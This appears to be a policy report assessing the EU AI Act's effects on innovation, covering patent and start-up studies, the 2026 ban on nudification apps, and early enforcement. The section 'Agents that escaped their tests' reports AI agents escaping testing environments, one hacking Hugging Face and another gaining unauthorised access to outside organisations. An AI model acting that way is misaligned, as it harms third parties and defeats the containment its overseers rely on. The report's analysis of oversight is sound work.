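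Subsidies make the effect of the rules even harder to isolate. The EU paired the Green Deal with a €1 trillion investment plan. Tomić and Dragičević say it paired the AI Act with the €43 billion Chips Act and about €15.3 billion of research funding. The researchers acknowledge that in both cases the money and the rules increased so nearly together that no statistical method could separate their effects, so they attribute the results to the whole package. For AI, even this credits the package with too much, because the Chips Act became law in September 2023 and cannot have paid for inventions from 2021.

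The Green Deal result has a similar problem with dates, since the "after" period includes 2019 but the EU only announced the programme that December. Europe was also already a leader in climate technology. Tomić and Dragičević think the Green Deal probably consolidated that lead rather than creating it, which is sensible and fits the earlier research on carbon prices and car standards.

### The privacy patents that changed sides

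The EU did not subsidise privacy technology on the scale that it subsidised batteries or chips, so Tomić and Dragičević treat the GDPR as their clearest test of regulation alone. Privacy patents grew by about 25 percentage points less in Europe than in the United States. But high-quality patents grew by more in Europe, by 70.9% compared with 44.2% in the United States. The researchers define these as patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three. They suggest that the GDPR discouraged trivial patents while encouraging substantial ones.

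The filter selects patents from international teams, so it is a weak test of an invention's quality. A team from Munich, Vienna and Milan passes whatever the quality of its work, while a team from Boston, Austin and Seattle fails because all its members are in one country. The filter hardly changed the American growth rate, so nearly all of the reversal came from a rise in cross-border European patents. The GDPR might have caused that rise, but so might EU research programmes that bring together partners from several countries. Counting how often later patents cite each invention would be a better test of quality.

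The GDPR may have caused some of the American growth in privacy patents, which would fit American companies' dominance of the privacy-technology industry. If so, the law steered inventors successfully, and subtracting American growth from European growth would make it look as if the law had failed.

### Other measures in the same study

Tomić and Dragičević checked their patent results against research spending and say the two are consistent. Neither measure shows a decline in Europe, but they differ on whether the EU or the United States did better. The AI patents favoured the EU, while research spending as a share of GDP rose by 4.4% in the EU and 10.5% in the United States between 2018–20 and 2021–23. Research spending also covers every industry, so it could hardly reveal an effect of the AI Act.

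Tomić and Dragičević also tested Draghi's claim about talent. In 2022, European companies and institutions applied for about 98 AI patents whose inventors lived in the United States, and American ones applied for about 77 whose inventors lived in the EU. They conclude that the brain drain runs toward Europe. But patent records give an inventor's current address, so a French researcher who has moved to California counts as an American inventor. The figures show which laboratories work for foreign owners, but not how many people left.

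The study's Brexit analysis compares the EU with Britain, which has left the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act. British AI patents grew by 51%, against 87% in the EU. This is some evidence against the view that lighter rules quickly increase innovation, though leaving the EU disrupted British research in ways unrelated to AI law.

Patents are a particularly weak measure of innovation in AI. European patent law excludes computer programs as such, and a company can release a leading model without patenting anything. American companies also file many patents only in the United States. If the AI Act made Europe a less attractive market, some of them might stop applying to the European Patent Office, which would raise Europe's share of the applications there even if European companies filed no more than before.

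### A Europe made of other countries

Comparing the EU with the United States assumes that the two would have developed alike without the law. Researchers can build a better comparison with synthetic control, which uses a weighted average of several unregulated places. They choose the weights so that the average follows the same path as the regulated place before the law, then check whether the two diverge afterwards.

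Suppose the EU scores 10, 12 and 14 on some measure of AI patenting in the three years before a law. The United States scores 12, 14 and 16, and Japan scores 8, 10 and 12, so the average of the two matches the EU's score each year. If the United States rises to 20 and Japan to 14 after the law, their average rises to 17, which is the score researchers would expect for the EU without the law. If the EU actually scores 15, they would attribute the 2-point shortfall to the law.

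For the AI Act, Tomić and Dragičević compared the EU with a mixture of countries that was about half the United States, with the rest from the United Kingdom, South Korea and Switzerland. In 2021 the EU's share of core AI patents was 3.8 percentage points above the mixture's. Before 2021 the mixture's share had typically differed from the EU's by about 5 points. The study seems to report both numbers in the same units, and if so, the apparent gain is smaller than the method's usual error.

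Researchers check whether a result could be due to chance by repeating the exercise for each country in the comparison group, as if it had passed the law. If countries with no AI Act show gaps as large as the EU's, the EU's gap is weak evidence that the Act had an effect. Tomić and Dragičević compared the EU with 11 such countries, and the EU ranked seventh of the 12. This gives a p-value of 7/12, or 0.583, so a result at least as extreme would appear more than half the time even if the Act had no effect.

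The ranking has 12 places, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/12, or about 0.083. Researchers usually call a result significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. This test could not have met that standard even if the EU had ranked first, so the lack of a significant result is not evidence that the Act was harmless.

The GDPR result was 4.6 points below the mixture of other countries, which suggests a loss, but its p-value was 0.25, so chance could easily have produced a gap that large. For the Green Deal, no combination of countries resembled the EU closely enough for a comparison, because none had patented as much climate technology. Tomić and Dragičević rely on agreement between several methods rather than on any single estimate. Most of those methods use the same patents and the same short period, however, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

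### Medical devices

In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) examined medical devices that use AI, such as software that helps read scans. They compared the periods before and after the Act was announced, using six years of data on approved devices, new patents and venture capital for health start-ups. They found no sustained, statistically significant change in most of the data. The exception was a set of OECD figures in which the averages for EU and non-EU countries differed.

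The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore took this to mean that the feared exodus had not yet shown up in the figures. That summary is fair as long as it includes "yet", because a study can fail to find a change either when nothing changed or when the numbers are too small and erratic to reveal it. If approvals normally vary between 40 and 60 a year, the effect of a law that prevents five of them will take a long time to detect.

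The EU's stricter Medical Device Regulation began to apply in May 2021, a month after the Commission proposed the AI Act, so either law could have caused any fall in approvals after that spring. Finding no lasting fall is therefore mildly reassuring about both laws.

The result may not hold for other products, because makers of medical devices are used to documenting and testing products for regulators, while a start-up that writes hiring software usually is not. Even for medical devices, the law firm Browne Jacobson warns that companies will seek approval where it is faster if the EU's overlapping requirements become too complex. The duties that most worry lawyers will not apply to these devices until August 2028, so nobody can check the prediction yet.

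### Fewer new AI companies

The most negative result comes from a student thesis completed at the Politecnico di Milano in December 2025. The thesis uses records of more than 55,000 AI start-ups from 2005 to 2023, taken from Crunchbase, a commercial database. Using a difference-in-differences comparison, the students found that the number of new AI companies in the EU fell significantly relative to the United States after April 2021. The result held when they varied the method and added other countries. They attribute the fall to uncertainty and expected compliance costs, and describe the discouraging effect as temporary.

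A thesis gets less outside scrutiny than a journal article, so its finding needs support from other researchers before policymakers rely on it. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of Tomić and Dragičević's discussion paper. That study's data are better suited to the question because they extend more than two years past the proposal and count young companies, which in theory should suffer most from fixed costs.

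The weak point is the comparison with the United States. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, in the middle of the "after" period, and set off a rush to found AI companies. In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) found that once generative AI spread, industries more exposed to it saw 20% more start-ups than less exposed ones. A growing share of those start-ups sold AI products. The boom was strongest in the United States, which produced the leading models and had more venture capital available to start-ups.

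Suppose Europe and America each produce 1,000 new AI companies a year before the AI Act is proposed, and the AI boom then raises the number to 1,200 in Europe and 1,500 in America. Difference-in-differences assumes that Europe would have matched America's growth without the proposal, so it yields an estimated loss of 300 European companies a year, even though Europe produces 200 more than before. Europe's reliance on bank loans and the small size of its venture funds, both on Bradford's list of obstacles, might explain the entire shortfall, rather than the AI Act. Those obstacles matter more in a boom funded by venture capital. AI attracted nearly half of the world's venture funding by late 2025, according to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025).

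Comparing Europe with the rest of the world helps only if the generative AI boom affected other countries as little as it affected Europe. The timing of the decline would be more useful. If European start-ups fell behind during the 19 months between the Act's proposal and the release of ChatGPT, the boom cannot be the cause. Even then, the Act would not be the only possible explanation, since 2021 was a record year for American venture capital and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 hurt Europe's economy more than America's.

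The thesis also found that the GDPR had only a slight and temporary effect on AI start-ups, which is another reason for caution. The GDPR was a finished law with large fines, while the AI Act in 2021 was a proposal that lawmakers could still rewrite or reject. The proposal may have worried AI founders more because it was aimed directly at AI. But a larger effect from a draft than from a law in force suggests that something else happened after 2021.

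The thesis and the patent study can both be right. Large companies file many of the patents, and they could have continued their research while some founders chose another field or another country. The studies also cover different years, because the AI patent data end in 2021, before most of the start-ups in question would have appeared.

### What investors and buyers did

Share prices react to news at once, so they offer evidence without years of later data. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, an International Monetary Fund working paper from August 2026, examines how they moved when the Commission proposed the Act. Companies with both a strong EU presence and fast-growing AI hiring earned higher returns than others around the announcement. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI and for companies with experience of complying with regulation. The paper calls this experience "jurisdictional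 capital".

Investors seem to have expected the Act to favour companies that already had experience with European law. This finding compares share prices between companies, so it would hold whether these companies' shares rose by 2% while others stayed level or fell by 1% while others fell by 3%. The paper also finds that such companies earned a growing proportion of their revenue in the EU when their competitors were less established there. The effect on innovation is unclear, because Europe may have gained more careful suppliers or lost competition from newcomers.

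Investors reacted more sharply to a restriction that took effect immediately. Italy blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over privacy concerns, and the service returned about four weeks later. Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* summarises a study by Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues, who compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, the shares of Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7%. The case shows that share prices can respond when an AI rule imposes costs on companies. It is a poor guide to the size of the AI Act's effect, because Italy suddenly took a working tool away from everyone, whereas the Act's high-risk duties leave products legal and give companies years of warning.

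Among studies of AI buyers, Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to testing the argument that trust speeds up adoption. They use survey data on AI use in 24 industries across 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. In industries that rely heavily on digital technology, AI use was lower where a country's rules for digital markets were stricter. This does not support the trust argument, but the researchers measured those rules as they stood before 2021, so the study does not directly test the Act's effect.

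Companies in the same survey reported what kept them from using AI. Over time, worries about legal uncertainty, ethics and privacy became less closely linked to low adoption, while a lack of data, skills or compatible systems became more closely linked to it. A defender of the Act could argue that its arrival reassured people, but they may also have grown used to the technology. Comparing the 15 countries cannot show whether the Act made the difference, because all of them were getting the same law at the same time. Either way, changing the rules would do little for a company that has no one who can install an AI system.

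### Measuring a law before it applies

The patent and start-up data used to study the AI Act all come from before it became law, and its high-risk duties still do not apply. These studies can therefore detect only how people reacted to the law they expected. In 2021 they expected a different law, one that had no rules for general-purpose models and whose high-risk list could still change.

Companies' expectations can make the Act's effect look larger or smaller than it is. A hiring program that a founder abandons after reading an alarming article about the draft counts as a loss, even if the final duties would have been manageable. A large company that puts off dealing with the Act will show no effect until the deadline is close.

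The exemption for systems already on the market may distort the figures further, because it gives companies a reason to launch early. Suppose companies would normally launch 100 high-risk systems a year, but the exemption leads them to bring 30 launches forward from 2028 to 2027. Launches would rise to 130 in 2027 and drop to 70 in 2028, leaving the two-year total unchanged. Researchers whose data ended in 2027 would conclude that the Act had stimulated innovation, while those who compared 2028 with 2027 would report a 46% fall.

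None of this research tests steering within AI, either, because neither the patent classes nor the start-up counts separate harmful products from harmless ones.

A better study would compare uses just inside the high-risk category with similar uses just outside it, before and after December 2027. In education, it could compare programs that grade exams with programs that only adapt lessons. If the Act steers companies, lesson-adapting programs should grow and exam-grading programs should shrink relative to them. If it mainly suppresses innovation, both should shrink, since investors would avoid the whole field. If companies merely relabel grading programs as lesson-adapting ones, the statistics will look like successful steering, so researchers would also have to check whether teachers still use the relabeled programs to decide grades.

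## The ban on nudification apps as a test case

The AI Act has banned nudification apps since 2 December 2026. These apps are feasible and profitable, and almost nobody defends them. The case largely avoids the usual dispute over whether a product is worth having, so it is easier to ask whether companies build harmful things for profit and whether a law can stop them.

### The market and its victims

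To make realistic fake nudes from photographs, early users depended on face-swapping programs that required a lot of technical expertise, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the message board 4chan. Diffusion models, the technology behind most AI image generators, removed that barrier. On a typical site today, a user signs up with an email address, uploads a portrait and gets the first few images free, according to Köver's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026). Many sites can also turn a photograph into an explicit video.

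The victims are overwhelmingly women and girls. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs). Using a broad measure, they linked 50 MEPs to deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the women. They found manipulated images still online for eight MEPs, all women, while 22 appeared on pages that link to a nudification tool next to the politician's portrait or biography. Some of the other search results pointed to material that may never have existed. Saliou (2026) reports in *Union européenne : 138 députées victimes de deepfakes pornographiques* that the same think tank, Agora Digitale Transformation, separately counted 138 targeted women in the EU's national parliaments, or 7.3% of the women there. Such searches work only for public figures, so they miss victims such as a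 schoolgirl whose classmates share a fake in a private chat.

The ten most popular nudification sites received more than 38 million visits in October 2026, including 6.3 million from the EU, according to traffic estimates that Mantzarlis and Shultz (2026) cite in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*. There are fewer users than visits because people return, but the count also leaves out chatbots, phone apps and programs that people run on their own computers. The only revenue figure is a rough estimate from Indicator, the publication Mantzarlis and Shultz write for. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites that estimate as over $36 million for the whole market, which is very little money for the amount of harm involved.

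The sites relied on other companies' services. In an audit of 85 sites, Indicator found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 and that Google's login service worked on 53. Sites can charge customers through card companies and cryptocurrencies. In December 2026 Mantzarlis and Shultz found that sites still relied on Cloudflare and Google, and that the platform behind one site had advertisements on Meta. At least two sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba releases for anyone to download. Nobody has published what these suppliers earn from nudification, but the amount is probably trivial for companies of their size, so they could drop such customers at little cost.

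### How Grok put the apps on the agenda

Nudification apps had caused scandals for years before MEPs began pushing for a ban. Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, drew the most public attention to the problem. In the winter of 2025–26, Köver writes, users used Grok to produce countless sexualised fakes of people without their consent, including children. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban to the global outrage that followed.

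Unlike the small sites, Grok offered nudification to a mass audience, and its maker sold it as a general chatbot. A ban limited to products intended for nudification would not have covered it.

The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not include a ban on nudification apps. Parliament added one to its position in March 2026, and negotiators agreed to it on 7 May. In June Parliament approved the whole amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The vote also covered the postponement of the high-risk duties, so the tally doesn't measure opposition to the ban. The amendment became law in July, four months after Parliament added the ban to its position, whereas the original Act took more than three years.

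Several laws already applied to the images or the sites:

- The GDPR requires a legal basis for processing someone's photograph.
- The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to deal with illegal content.
- A 2024 directive on violence against women tells member states to criminalise making and publishing sexual fakes of people without their consent, though they have until June 2027 to do so.
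- Since August 2026 the AI Act itself has required labels on deepfakes.

Shultz and colleagues argue that the EU's rules failed victims because they applied only after the harm was done, left victims to find and report the images, and put the strongest duties on the largest platforms. Most of the material is on small sites, often outside the EU. Neither the DSA nor the GDPR sets a fixed deadline for removing an image, while new American and British rules require removal within 48 hours. Labels help even less, since a fake nude can humiliate the person in it even if everyone knows it is fake. Lawmakers thought the rules lacked an explicit ban on supplying nudification apps.

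### What the ban covers

The European Union's 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, bans AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material regardless of consent, with exceptions for activities such as police investigations and safety testing.

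| Who | What the ban covers | What stays legal |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a system meant for such images | Selling it or making it available | Systems that reliably collect and prove the consent of the adult depicted |
| Provider of a general image tool or chatbot | Offering it without adequate safeguards, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it | Offering it with adequate safeguards |
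| Deployer | Using any system in order to make such images | Other uses, and images produced by accident |

Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abuse. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or people report. For a dedicated app, a checkbox where the user promises to have permission would almost certainly fall short, because it doesn't show that the person in the photograph consented.

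The ban does not cover cartoons, nudes of people nobody can identify, medical images made with consent, or programs that let shoppers try on clothes virtually without exposing the shopper. Lawmakers restricted a use of image technology without stopping companies from improving the technology itself, an approach similar to the one Vestager's two facial recognition examples support.

Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that the ban covers anyone who uses an app to create fake nude images. That is probably too broad, because the AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional reasons. A photographer who sells these images is a deployer under the Act, but the case of a pupil who makes one of a classmate is probably a matter for criminal law or the school.

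Breaking the ban carries the Act's highest fines, which for a small firm are at most 7% of turnover. If the 85 sites that Indicator audited shared $36 million equally, each would take in about $424,000 and face a fine of at most about $30,000. As in the earlier example of the two products, the power to take a product off the market would then matter much more than the fine.

### The first days of the ban

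On the morning of 2 December, Mantzarlis and Shultz could still open nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites from Germany and Italy. The only one that seemed to be gone operated under Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Its owners may have feared an EU authority more than their competitors did, but one site is weak evidence.

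Mantzarlis and Shultz also tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a nonexistent woman or man, to avoid violating a real person. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began to undress it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main precaution seemed to be asking users to confirm that they had consent. But a fake nude of a nonexistent person is legal, and a site could claim that it would have refused a real photograph. That claim is hard to believe, but outsiders cannot disprove it without using a real person's picture. Mantzarlis and Shultz therefore suggest that regulators either inspect how sites process uploads or allow tests with photographs donated by volunteers.

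The European Commission turned first to the companies through which people find the apps. According to its announcement, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, it used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta whether they have assessed the risks properly and what they do to keep users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. It also published draft guidelines on the ban, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027. Operators of nudification sites already know what their products do, so the lack of final guidance mainly affects makers of general image tools, who will have to judge for some time whether their safeguards are adequate.

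National authorities are responsible for most of the sites, while the AI Office supervises chatbots built into very large platforms, such as Grok. Some national authorities are better prepared than others. According to Köver, Germany's Federal Network Agency has received more than 40 new posts for AI work. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, set up its AI office only five months before the ban. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green MEP who has herself been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". Her party complained on the ban's first day that Austria had still not named an authority, 16 months after the deadline (Grüne, 2026).

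At least nine of the ten largest providers had not left the market by the deadline, although they had known since May that the ban was coming. The announcement of a large fine was not enough to make them leave. It would still be unfair to call the ban a failure because regulators had not closed the sites within a day.

### Did profit lead companies to build it?

Nudification apps meet all five premises of the economic claim about unregulated companies. They meet the last one because neither privacy law nor public disgust made the apps unprofitable to sell.

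Established companies were mostly more careful, as the weaker form of the claim would predict. OpenAI and Google block requests for nude pictures of real people, although users can get around the blocks. But Grok, a famous product, made such images for a huge audience, so concern for reputation does not reliably restrain even large companies.

Nudification apps are good evidence that harmful products get built, but they cannot show how often. People know about these apps because somebody made them and they caused a scandal. Harmful products that companies decided against leave much less evidence, so one notorious example is bound to make restraint look rarer than it may be.

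### Offshore sites and free models

Only about a sixth of the top ten sites' visits come from the EU. A site that lost them all would still have more than 31 million visits a month, so it has little reason to change its product worldwide. If its owners also live outside the EU and keep no money there, collecting a fine may be impossible.

The sites do depend on other companies, which are easier to reach. MrDeepFakes, a deepfake pornography site with more than 650,000 users, survived years of complaints but shut down in May 2025 after an essential service provider permanently withdrew and the site lost its data. The provider and its reasons remain unknown. The new ban puts no direct duty on hosts, payment firms or login providers that merely serve a nudification site. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to add such duties and to make search engines remove every result for a website that authorities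 have seized.

Freely downloadable models such as Stable Diffusion are harder to control, because people can run them on their own computers and remove the safeguards. According to Köver, the new rules treat a deliberately modified model as a new system, for which the person who modified it is liable. This partly addresses a concern of AlgorithmWatch, a civil society group, which warned that making the original developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse open research and leave the market to a few large companies. However, the authorities may now have to find thousands of anonymous individuals instead of one developer.

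A ban on supplying nudification apps adds something to criminal law even if some apps evade it. Prosecutors have to deal with offenders one at a time, some of them children, and often only after a victim has discovered the image and worked out who made it. A supply ban can target the websites, ten of which account for millions of visits a month from the EU. Few people could make these images when it required technical expertise, so removing the apps from app stores and search results could deter many casual users, even if determined ones find another way.

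Visitor numbers may eventually show whether this happens. If monthly visits from the EU fell from 6.3 million to 3 million while visits from elsewhere stayed the same, that would suggest the ban had roughly halved use of these sites in Europe. Researchers would still have to check whether Europeans had switched to new sites, to models on their own computers, or to software that hides their location.

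Fewer visits to nudification sites would be a success, but not steering in the full sense, because these apps have no acceptable version. The ban can steer the makers of general image tools, who can keep selling nearly everything they sell now if they invest in filters and in training their models to refuse nudification requests. Grok and its competitors are therefore a better test of steering than the small sites.

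### Why the cost is small here

Europe loses very little if the ban works. Nudification apps bring in tiny revenue compared with the tens of billions of euros that forecasters expected Europeans to invest in AI each year, and their purpose is to violate people. The cost to legitimate companies is also modest, since leading developers already had safeguards. However, a cautious filter may refuse to produce a legal medical illustration, and a small developer may find state-of-the-art safeguards expensive.

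Lawmakers had little benefit to weigh against the harm of nudification apps, because the harm is what customers pay for. High-risk uses such as hiring and medicine are very different. Software that reads medical scans is useful, and the harm comes from mistakes that nobody wants. Lawmakers then have to decide how much testing to require, knowing that each requirement delays good products as well as bad ones. Hardly anyone is worse off if the rules on nudification apps are too strict, but if the rules on scan-reading software are too strict, patients may die of cancers it would have found.

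Enforcement should be easier for high-risk uses than for nudification apps. Companies that sell software to hospitals and employers usually have a name, an address and customers who ask about the law, so an authority can find and fine them. If nudification sites survive the ban, that will not mean the high-risk duties are unenforceable, and even their disappearance would not show whether those duties are worth what they cost.

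## The Act in practice and the 2026 amendment

The first eight bans took effect on 2 February 2025, almost two years before the ban on nudification apps, but no authority could enforce them for 18 months. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published in May, the enforcement rules would start only on 2 August 2026, and member states were still choosing their authorities. National governments told the Commission that they had too little practical experience to judge whether the bans worked.

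Many governments missed the August 2025 deadline to name a national contact point. In March 2026, only eight of 27 were on the Commission's list, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The briefing also reports researchers' concern that countries will enforce the Act unevenly. Luis Garicano, writing in Silicon Continent, quotes a lawyer friend who thinks some governments may keep their country attractive to AI companies by leaving the national authority too weak to do much.

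### Few cases under the bans

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a fine for a prohibited practice under the AI Act. Any report of one from before August 2026 is almost certainly mistaken or about another law. Denmark is one of the few countries known to have checked companies. Its digital agency had completed its first inspections for prohibited practices by September 2026, in telemarketing and other industries, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026).

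Authorities have pursued similar conduct under older laws. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority used the GDPR to fine Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a database of faces scraped from the internet, a practice the AI Act now bans. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act over Grok's sexualised images, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) recounts. These cases weaken the claim that such uses were unregulated before the AI Act, though the GDPR fine did not stop Clearview from operating.

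There is also no well-documented case of a company withdrawing a product because of one of the first eight bans. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire software that infers emotions from faces, but this was before lawmakers added the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools to the draft. Microsoft cited privacy and the lack of scientific agreement about emotions.

The absence of cases could mean that companies quietly dropped banned products, never planned any, or are selling them unnoticed. In the earlier example of the two products, a company switched to the less harmful one once it thought its chance of being caught was above about 6%, but before August 2026 that chance was practically zero.

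The Commission also had to consider whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses needed changing. It received 547 responses to a consultation in 2025, and just over 10% of respondents wanted more bans. It also examined a database with 3,791 AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, most drawn from news reports around the world. It proposed no immediate changes to the high-risk list, partly because the high-risk duties did not apply yet.

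Two of the uses the Commission considered for the high-risk list were personalised learning and chatbots that offer emotional support to people with mental health problems. One government was worried about personalised learning. The Commission found little evidence of serious harm, and no incidents, from programs that people use to teach themselves, so it saw no reason to add them. The chatbots caused more concern, but most of them do not fit any of the high-risk uses now listed, and the Commission decided to keep watching them. This is a reasonable response to thin evidence, but it lets a widely used and possibly harmful product stay outside the high-risk tier while officials gather more evidence.

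### The code of practice

The duties for general-purpose models have had more visible effects, partly because a single office enforces them and only a few companies develop the leading models. The duties have applied since August 2025. A month earlier, independent experts completed a code of practice that sets out one way to comply, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

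OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Neither company is known to have been penalized for its decision.

The signatures changed less than they might seem to. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published policies for dealing with dangerous capabilities before the code existed, so its safety chapter partly codified what they already did. The newer element is that a public authority can ask for the evidence and fine a company that does not provide it.

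Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in their dealings with the EU, describes supervision before August 2026 as very cooperative. On 24 August, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office expected companies to have their documentation ready, and asked providers of the most capable models additional questions about systemic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests dealt with cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that they went to dozens of companies.

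A separate code covers the duty to mark AI-generated content. More than 180 organisations had signed it by August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). OpenAI, one of them, now attaches a digitally signed record of origin to its output and uses SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google developed. It has extended both to audio. Adopting a rival's watermark changes what a company's engineers build, and the Act gives companies a reason to do it. But OpenAI was already labelling some images in 2024 and might have continued without the law.

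### Agents that escaped their tests

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 were the first serious test of the rules for general-purpose models. An OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, adds that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

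*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a corporate blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts may be true if OpenAI sent the notice after the post or Benifei did not know about it.

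Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of models that escape from a test, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. The developers had not planned to test their agents on other companies' systems, but the agents ended up there. If the exemption applies, a law meant to control the most capable models has a gap at the stage when developers know least about what a model will do.

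*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier called the Act "fully enforced" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models. "Fully enforced" was an exaggeration, since the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

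The Act has therefore made two leading developers answer questions they might otherwise have declined. It did not prevent the incidents, although both companies had signed the code. It is too early to tell whether the AI Office will lead them to build stronger testing environments. The companies had good reasons to do so anyway, including angry victims and the risk of lawsuits.

The Office also has few staff. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The channel may be more useful than extra inspectors, because employees are usually the first to know when a company's documents do not match its conduct.

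### Products that reached Europe late

In the best-known cases of AI products reaching Europeans late or not at all, the companies mostly cited laws other than the AI Act. Critics still often present such products as proof of the Act's downsides.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | Arrived in July 2023, months after its American launch | GDPR |
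| Meta AI, the assistant in Facebook and WhatsApp | Meta paused the launch in June 2024 and began it in March 2025 | GDPR |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | Meta withheld them from July 2024 | Mainly the GDPR, though Meta blamed regulation in general |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months late | Digital Markets Act |
| Live translation through Apple's AirPods | Arrived in December 2025, about three months late | Digital Markets Act |

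The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest platforms to open parts of their systems to competitors. Apple said that doing this for its new features could endanger users' privacy and security. This explanation also served Apple's interests, because it wants the EU to repeal the law. But in 2024 Apple offered Apple Intelligence in Europe on Macs while withholding it from iPhones. The DMA's obligations cover the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, whereas the AI Act treats both alike. This is good evidence that the AI Act did not keep the feature off European iPhones.

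Meta's dispute was over its plan to train its models on Europeans' public posts, which Ireland's data protection authority asked it to delay. When Meta withheld the Llama models that handle images, it cited only an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. News reports linked the decision to the GDPR, but Meta's wording does not rule out the AI Act as a partial cause.

Erixon makes a similar point about the DMA in *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?* and adds that companies have also cited the Data Act, a law on access to data from connected devices, as a reason for keeping new AI services out of Europe. The Palo Alto entrepreneur with the tutoring software did blame the AI Act, but seems to have misread it.

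The delays still did harm. Europeans waited for useful products, and a start-up in Lisbon that wanted to build on Meta's newest models had to choose others. But the delays count against EU digital law as a whole, and a company deciding whether to launch in Europe has to consider all of it. That is why Erixon, who runs the free-trade think tank ECIPE, suspects changing the AI Act alone would have little effect on Europe's economy. If he is right, repealing the Act would not have brought Apple's or Meta's products to Europe sooner.

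### Sandboxes with few participants

Regulatory sandboxes are the Act's main tool for limiting how much it hinders innovation. The original Act required every member state to have at least one by August 2026. Spain started early and chose 12 AI systems for its first round in 2025. Twelve systems were enough to help officials write practical guides for other companies, but far too few to affect how much AI Europe produces. Most countries were not on the Commission's list of contact points in March 2026, so few are likely to have had a sandbox running on time.

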